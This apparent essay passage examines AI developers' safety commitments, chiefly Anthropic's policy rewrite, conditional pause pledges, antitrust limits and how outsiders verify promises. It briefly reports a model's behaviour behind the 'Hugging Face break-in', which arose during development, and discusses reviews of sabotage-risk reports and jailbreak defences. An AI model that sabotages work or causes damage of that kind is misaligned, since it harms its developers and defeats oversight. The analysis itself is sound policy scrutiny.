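His most interesting argument is that the old policy put pressure on employees to find that a model had not crossed a threshold. The tests were too ambiguous to settle the matter, and a company in that position can easily convince itself of the answer that suits it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping novices to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

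Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once candor could no longer force it to pause. The November announcement fits this prediction well. Anthropic declared a threshold met before it was sure that any existing model had met it. Under the old policy, it would have had strong reasons not to do so. Another explanation is that the announcement appeared in a prospectus, and a company that hides important risks from investors can face legal trouble.

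The old policy also had successes, which Karnofsky describes. The main one was protection against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to make a model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments, including some with other priorities, had to cooperate to build the classifiers into products, deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the RSP, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

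He concludes that ambitious but achievable goals motivate people best, and that the jailbreak goal was one. But Anthropic met that goal under a policy that required safeguards before it could launch models. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will create the same urgency, because missing one doesn't stop anything. Karnofsky accepts that this is an open question. The Roadmap's early results are mildly encouraging, but none of its completed goals seems to have required Anthropic to give up much.

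### The critics' case

Most of the critics Mowshowitz quotes don't claim that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like the company to stop building more capable models, but for other reasons. He objects that Anthropic should never have published the promise, that it gained a great deal from it, and that it should answer for breaking it.

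Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, said that Anthropic had gained from the commitments. He said its staff had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He suspected, but could not confirm, that the commitments had also helped to attract investors.

Thomas accepted part of this. Thomas thought employees probably had used the policy against critics, and that it had played some role in recruitment, though the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. Thomas disagreed about regulation, because the voluntary commitments were meant to show lawmakers what they could require. Thomas declined to comment on investors, except to note that Anthropic's first big funding round came well before the policy.

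It is hard to establish how many people relied on the promise. Karnofsky told critics that he had seen many general claims but surprisingly few details about who had promised what, and who had changed their plans as a result. The challenge is fair, although people rarely record why they took a job. The best evidence is Thomas's admission, since employees have little reason to exaggerate how much their company's promises influenced recruits.

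The claim about regulation is weaker, because developers' voluntary frameworks, most of them modelled on Anthropic's, helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Nobody can know whether governments would have gone further without the frameworks. The withdrawal may have harmed researchers more directly. Mowshowitz says that much of the work on testing models for dangerous capabilities assumed that the results would determine when if-then commitments took effect. Since February, a worrying test result at Anthropic leads to a report and a discussion, but no longer to a promised halt. Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

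Critics were troubled by the timing as much as by the change itself. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. The old policy required a written case for safety at that point, not a pause, but Anthropic doubted it could meet the requirements of the next threshold. Karnofsky denies that a sudden rise in risk prompted the rewrite. He called the change urgent and wished it had come sooner because, he said, the old requirements were already distorting the company's work.

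Both descriptions of the timing can be true. A requirement starts to distort a company's plans when the company expects to face it soon, which is also when outsiders most want the company to meet it. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. By February 2026 Anthropic had already received most of the benefits of its promise, and most of the burdens were still to come.

Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when necessary, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Version 3.0 leaves some of that temptation, since Anthropic can still make the same argument in a Risk Report.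 Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic probably didn't breach the text of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force before the rewrite, described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. There is no good evidence that Anthropic broke that commitment while the version applied. The policy also let the board make changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic published the new version. Mowshowitz says the wording of version 1.0 implied a higher bar for changing commitments than Anthropic eventually applied. That is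 a reasonable complaint about the spirit of the policy, but Anthropic had replaced version 1.0 long before the rewrite.

Whether Anthropic misled people depends on what they had read or heard. Anyone who read the 2024 policy and its footnotes closely could see that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly, and that it could amend the document. But even that reader would have expected Anthropic to wait for such a rival, then admit the danger and lobby the government. Anthropic dropped the promise before any of this happened, and itself said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

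People who relied on what employees told them have a stronger complaint. Hubinger maintains that he said only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never change. His words can be read that way, but few people who asked whether Anthropic would really pause would have done so. Williams and Freund, who broadly support the rewrite, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

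The internal timetable makes this worse. According to Thomas, many employees could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions, in March and May, and kept the public commitment in both. It may have discussed the change for a year without deciding on it, and Thomas says there was never a single moment of decision, but it could have told outsiders that the promise was under review. On balance, a reasonable listener who trusted Anthropic's staff was misled, though probably more through carelessness and wishful thinking than a plan to deceive.

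Anthropic seems to have faced few consequences for the change, although most news coverage described it as a retreat. *The Wall Street Journal*'s headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME*, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." Eight months later, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published that October, Mowshowitz (2026) still called it "a frustrating company" but also credited it with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture.

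Anthropic lost some of its ability to make believable promises. Soon after the rewrite, Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" under version 3.0 to reporting on powerful internal models. Habryka objected to the word at once, and he and Mowshowitz proposed "intending" instead. Anthropic may regret losing this credibility if it needs people to trust a new promise at short notice.

Other developers may also find it harder to win trust. If careless companies conclude that they can make an impressive promise and withdraw it with few consequences, more of them will make one, and outsiders will learn less from such promises.

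Anthropic deserves credit for withdrawing its promise openly. Mowshowitz, who thinks it broke its word, still prefers this to keeping a promise on a website while ignoring it, or quietly rewriting it the night before a release. He expected Anthropic to carry on almost regardless of the risk, but promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In early December it was still too soon to know how long the pause would last or how much it would cost.

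## Promises to slow down if rivals do the same

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise that would have bound it whatever its rivals did. Since then it has mostly talked about slowing down together with others. In an essay on AI systems that could build their own successors, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This wording is a forecast rather than a promise, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes it as a sign that a market leader is prepared to halt its most lucrative work.

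A conditional commitment protects a developer from slowing down alone while a rival overtakes it, so it is much easier to make than an unconditional promise to pause. It is also very hard to break. If two developers each promise to slow down if the other does, both could continue at full speed for years without breaking their promises, because neither condition would have been met.

### Two games that developers might be playing

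Whether conditional promises can slow anyone down depends on what each developer wants most. The two tables below show invented payoffs for two developers, A and B, with A's payoff first in each cell.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer's favourite outcome is to race while the other slows.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing too and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both slowed.

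In an assurance game, each developer would rather slow down alongside its rival than race ahead of it.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer with these payoffs would keep a promise to slow down if its rival does, but it gets 0 if it slows alone. If developer A thinks there is a chance *p* that developer B will slow, slowing is worth 8*p* to A on average and racing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A slows only if *p* is at least 50%. Two developers that would both prefer to slow down together may therefore race because they don't trust each other.

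A mutual slowdown is harder to achieve with more developers if a single holdout is enough to spoil it. Suppose each rival has an independent 80% chance of slowing down. The chance that three rivals all slow down is 51%, which is just enough for a developer with the second table's payoffs to slow down too. With four rivals, the chance falls to 41%, and the developer races.

In an assurance game, good evidence that a rival is slowing down is enough to persuade a developer to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence doesn't help by itself, because a developer gains by racing when its rival slows down. There must also be a penalty for racing, or a credible threat that the rival will speed up again. If racing against a developer that had slowed down carried a penalty of 3, the payoff for doing so in the first table would fall from 8 to 5. Both developers would then prefer slowing together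 to any other outcome, but A would need to be 67% sure that B would slow down before taking the risk.

In September 2026, Amodei described something like the second game when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may well mean it, but a developer in the first game would say the same, because it gains most when its rivals believe it and slow down.

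Karnofsky thinks neither picture fits the real race, because some developers would treat another's pause as a chance to get ahead. That would mean the players have different payoffs. If A has the preferences in the second table and B has those in the first, B races whatever A does, and A knows this, so it races too. A's promise to slow down if B does is sincere but has no effect, because B never slows down. Karnofsky is probably right that developers differ in this way. This is a strong argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against conditional promises, since A loses little by making one and a law could later change B's mind.

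Developers may also race because each trusts itself more than the others. Felstead notes that if every lab believes it is more careful than its competitors, every lab concludes that it should keep going. Roger Dearnaley illustrated this with rough numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post. If you think things have an 80% chance of going well when you build AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, you would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But a rival may hold the same estimates in reverse, in which case both race and at least one of them is mistaken. If slowing down together would raise the chance to 90% whoever finished first, both should prefer it.

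### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The condition is that a rival gets close first, so OpenAI wouldn't need to trust anyone else to slow down. In terms of the first table, OpenAI would accept the 0 and leave the rival with the 8. That makes sense only for an organisation that cares more about a safe outcome than about its own place in it, as OpenAI said it did in 2018.

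OpenAI seems never to have withdrawn the clause or said that it applied, so the promise still stands, at least formally.

It is less clear what the promise in OpenAI's Charter requires. The rival has to be "value-aligned" as well as safety-conscious, and has to come close to AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and offers "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" only as an example of a trigger. OpenAI decides whether these conditions have been met.

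Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and in November Anthropic said that AI was dramatically accelerating the company's own research. OpenAI could reasonably answer that its own models are just as close to AGI, so Anthropic isn't ahead in the relevant sense, and that Anthropic's safety record is disputed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

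But OpenAI could give one of these answers in almost any race. When the leaders are level, it can say that no rival has come close to AGI first. When a rival pulls clearly ahead, OpenAI can question that rival's values, and any rival moving that fast will have done something it can cite. Hardly any conduct by OpenAI would clearly break the promise, so it would be unwise to count on it in a crunch period. OpenAI could easily improve the clause by naming somebody outside the company to decide whether a rival qualifies.

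### The September pledge

On Saturday 12 September 2026, at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By Berkowitz's timing, Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later; Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier"; and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay's direction was correct but the details still needed work.

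People soon described this as a pledge, which is generous. Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators access close to that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which concerns checking. The second and third, which cover slowing down, depend on other companies and on governments. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it.

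Musk, Altman and Hassabis supported the idea of slowing down but did not promise to do anything by any date. If a promise is an obligation that others can later judge, only one of the four statements made that day was a promise. Berkowitz reasonably wondered whether the four would agree on what "slow" means.

In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. The postponed share sale is better evidence than the post that Altman would give something up for safety, although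 companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

Anthropic went ahead with its own initial public offering (IPO), which raised $81 billion in November, the most on record. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes Amodei as very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO." This criticism is a little unfair, because selling shares isn't the same as speeding up, and some of the money may pay for safety work. Still, a company with thousands of new shareholders expecting growth has more to gain from racing. Karpf's broader argument, that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

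Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down at once. In theory, a refusal would reveal very little about a developer's motives, because a developer that expects its rivals to race will refuse to slow down alone whether it is greedy or merely prudent. The dare works better in practice because developers can slow down by degrees. A developer that is a few months ahead can give up some weeks and keep its lead, so refusing to do even that would reveal something about its motives.

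In the following months, there was more discussion of how to slow down than agreement to do so. The White House accord of 29 September added layers of oversight, and Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find pacing hard, and that getting every leading developer to agree on a method would be harder still.

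Also in October, readers of Anthropic's share prospectus took it to mean that most pacing would depend on what the whole industry did. That is consistent with Amodei's essay, in which the second and third steps always depended on other people. But the essay's most prominent sentence was that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, while the prospectus, as they understood it, emphasized that this would mostly wait for everyone else. Farrell and Gibbons's work on speakers with two audiences suggests giving more weight to the prospectus, because a company that misleads investors about its plans can be taken to court.

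### What the four developers have done since

A developer can slow down in at least three ways, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. It can delay training its next model, delay releasing a finished model to the public, or limit how it uses its strongest models inside the company.

If the worry is misuse by customers, delaying release helps most. Amodei's first worry in September was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. He thought this had already begun. Delaying release does nothing to slow it if the developer's own researchers keep using the model, and may even speed it up by freeing computing power that would have served customers.

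In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, before developers refine a model for particular kinds of work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) than it could provide at the time. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

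Anthropic has also paused model launches. It will try out an internal 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. During the wait, the company can keep using its existing models in this research.

Nolan adds that Anthropic has indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

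OpenAI's clearest slowdown involved real delays, but it came before the company's September pledge and so can't count as keeping it. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold.

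OpenAI has withheld a model too. Dearnaley guessed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI in the autumn for about as long as Anthropic was now delaying itself, but being delayed by problems is different from keeping a promise to slow down. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the company's latest position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as a starting point for shared standards, and also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They were proposing rules for everyone, as a developer with either the first or the second table's payoffs would.

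Google and Musk's company joined the White House accord. Since September, neither seems to have announced a delay in training or release, or a new limit on internal use. They may have slowed down without telling anyone, but that wouldn't reassure their rivals, who can respond only to a slowdown they know about.

### How much does six weeks cost?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic may therefore make as much progress in six weeks in late 2026 as it did in twelve weeks in 2025.

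Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reached a much smaller figure. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic can keep improving its methods and run other experiments while it waits. A training run that begins in January should therefore produce a better model than one that began in November.

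Both estimates could be roughly right, because they measure different things. Anthropic may lose six weeks of calendar time but almost no progress towards very powerful AI. It also gets six more weeks to prepare protections against theft before the next model exists. The delay is well worth it for a careful developer, but it is a weak signal of care because a careless developer could also accept it with little loss.

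By the same modelling, the 14-day wait matters more than the delay that made the headlines. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumptions that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. For now Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, so dropping it would not break a promise.

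Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Nobody outside the company can easily rule that out, though the embedded evaluators might be able to. Another commenter replied that passing off business as usual as a pause would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the delay harder to check than necessary by disclosing it at the end of November, when it was already under way, so there was no earlier promise to compare its conduct against.

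The staff moves are better evidence, because hundreds of colleagues would know if they were a sham, and taking senior people away from building models slows that work for as long as they are away. But investors don't seem to have seen the whole package as a heavy sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares rose that day.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances limit its choices in ways that aren't obvious. In this case, the company did more than Sacks's dare implied it would. It slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals, and did so after the midterm elections, which counts against Sacks's suggestion that the September statements might be an "election-season psyop". But Amodei had written in September that an extra year or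 two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is at most 12% of that time. If Anthropic is developing twice as fast as last year, it would have to stop development half the time to return to its old average speed.

### The lead over China

Even if every American developer kept its word, Amodei thinks their lead over Chinese companies would limit how much they could slow down. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead, which he considers a serious danger to national security.

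In November he said the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. If each six-week delay set the American companies back a full six weeks, four delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead, and eight would use up nearly all of a twelve-month one. If each delay sets them back only a few days, as Lifland's modelling suggests, China is a poor argument against such delays, though they also achieve less. A developer can't consistently claim credit for a delay as a great sacrifice while reassuring people that it barely affects the lead over China.

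The limit can change. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of advanced AI, and that their main task is not to waste it. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which would extend the lead and leave more room to slow down. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to hold China back and can take reasonable precautions. Amodei also wants to work with China on safety, and he welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Export controls may make that cooperation harder, because a government that is losing access to chips has less reason to believe that a joint slowdown is meant to protect everybody.

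Lifland thinks that Amodei relies too much on what America can do alone. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. In effect, this plan assumes that China might have the payoffs in the second table and gives up part of the lead to find out. Amodei's plan protects more of the lead but gives China less evidence that America would keep its side of an agreement.

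It isn't obvious which is wiser, since neither side's true preferences are public. But a promise to slow down that depends on the size of the lead over China is hard to enforce, because that size is a matter of judgement and developers have their own reasons to call it small. A developer that wants its promise to hold despite this should say in advance how it will measure the lead and how much of that lead it is willing to give up.

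### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, is another obstacle to a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

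Courts may not accept safety as a defense for an agreement between rivals to slow down. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and other hazards. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages worth three times the harm. They also can't count on a sympathetic federal administration to protect the company, because state attorneys general can sue on their own.

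The developers' legal risk depends on how firmly they bind themselves. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until everyone understands the danger and can manage it. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but it has little assurance that its rivals will follow. A formal agreement signed by all of them would give much better assurance, but a court might condemn it outright. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

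The features that would move developers from racing to slowing in the tables, such as verification and penalties for defecting, would also help to prove an illegal agreement. This partly excuses the vagueness of the September statements, because three executives who separately say that they like a rival's essay have agreed to very little, which is much safer legally than a contract. The overlap also means that, for now, the law may prevent anyone from meeting the condition in a promise to slow down once everyone has signed a verified agreement.

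Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". That suspicion has a real basis, because companies that agree to compete less can profit at their customers' expense even if no danger exists. The payoff tables don't show this because they leave out customers. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either, only a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion.

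Developers can lawfully do some things without an agreement. Amodei prefers what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and market pressure pushes others to copy it. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. This could well spread measures that require little sacrifice. It seems less likely to spread a long pause, because a rival that loses a few recruits may still gain more by overtaking Anthropic. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be safer, and thinks this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

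A law would avoid most of these problems. If Congress required every developer to stop at a stated threshold, or to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, companies that complied wouldn't be conspiring. The law would also bind rivals that might otherwise take advantage of another company's pause. Felstead thought in June that such a law was the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. In his November essay, Amodei asks for something close to it, including a power for the government to block dangerous training runs. Anthropic risks little by asking while no such law exists, so its conduct when a bill reaches Congress will be better evidence. Most of its promises to slow down depend on rivals doing the same, and if it supports a strict limit that would apply to its own next model, it will have helped to bring that about.

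## How outsiders check whether a promise was kept

Outsiders largely have to take Anthropic's six-week training delay on trust, as they do most safety promises. If nobody can see a breach, a developer loses no customers, staff or contracts over it, and *q* in the condition for keeping a promise is zero.

Outsiders can check whether a developer kept a promise by reading what it publishes or by relying on someone who inspects the company from inside. Anyone can read the publications, but this works only if the developer is honest and fairly open. An inspection usually requires the developer's permission, so the developer can influence who inspects, what they see and what they may tell others.

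### Scoring what companies publish

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, ranging from testing models to labelling AI-generated pictures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, became three indicators covering cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights.

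The researchers scored every company on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't. The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, equivalent to four.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about eight of the 15 available points. This is worrying because a thief who has a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards.

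But these scores measure what companies disclose, not what they do. A company that says nothing about its security gets zero, however good that security is, and a company with poor security could get full marks for a well-written web page. The researchers also left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so a newspaper report that a company had broken its word could not lower its score. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and that a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft.

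Some low scores may also reflect a poor fit between the promise and the company. The first version of the commitments, from July 2023, covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available, so a company that never built one had little to do. Apple signed a year after the first group and had only five months before the researchers stopped collecting documents, so its 13% score is weak evidence of bad faith.

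The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they have done to fulfill each part and which of those actions they would not have taken without the pledge. This would help outsiders distinguish changes made because of the pledge from existing practices, which currently earn a company the same credit.

The Seoul pledges of May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of published frameworks included only twelve companies.

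xAI produced only a draft in time for Paris, and said it would finish the document within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May 2025 that the date had passed. xAI published the full framework on 20 August, more than three months late. Nobody needed access to the company to establish this, since all they had to do was look for a document on a website. Finding out whether xAI then followed its framework is much harder, and that was the more important half of the Seoul pledge.

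The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to cover more than documents in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades the developers using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. No developer earned better than a C+ overall in either 2025 edition. The survey lets companies explain practices they haven't described elsewhere, but the institute mostly has to trust their answers. An answer is more useful if it names somebody who can contradict it. For instance, in the survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI listed the outside organisations that had tested its o3 model, and any of them could have objected if it hadn't tested the model.

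### A promise with a number in it

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. ("Compute" means computing power.)

OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research sounds much more exact than the White House commitments, but outsiders couldn't check it. They would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it went to this research, and which projects counted. OpenAI published none of this information.

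The wording also gave OpenAI a lot of flexibility. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and so had to spend 20 units on the problem by July 2027. It could have spent one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, and nobody could have said it was late before the deadline. If OpenAI's total had grown to 1,000 units by then, the promised 20 would have been only 2% of the total.

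The public's information came from insiders. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI broke up the team that month. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute and had never given it close to the promised 20%.

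In August 2024 Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as the promise from July 2023, but the terms had changed. The 20% was no longer based on the computing resources OpenAI had secured by 2023, so the commitment could be much larger. It also covered "safety efforts" instead of a specific research problem, and that term might include almost any work to improve a chatbot's behavior.

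OpenAI has not formally missed its deadline, since the four years don't end until July 2027. The evidence suggests it didn't treat the promise the way its own team had understood it. An outside accountant could have settled the matter by publishing one percentage each quarter, without revealing to rivals how much computing power OpenAI has.

### Testing a model before release

Evaluators can learn some things from using a model that they couldn't learn from its developer's website. According to OpenAI's survey answers, the testers for o3 included the US and British governments' AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model and the final candidates for release. It said it reported their findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided how much of their work appeared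 there.

Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer would probably hesitate to antagonize them. But a government may prefer to keep its findings secret, in which case only officials can use them to judge the developer.

Even a good test of a finished model can't show whether the developer kept most of its promises. It might reveal weak safeguards, but not that the company trained the model during a supposed pause or guarded its weights poorly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on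 the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The Hugging Face case is still strong evidence for it, because OpenAI had not released the model that did the damage.

### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone beyond testing by letting METR criticise its reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR considered the process a real advance but admitted that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

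The next year's reviews were tougher. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it.

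METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Someone who read only that report would have learned the right answer but not how badly Anthropic had argued for it. Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR published a second review to match, but METR advised people to read its original review.

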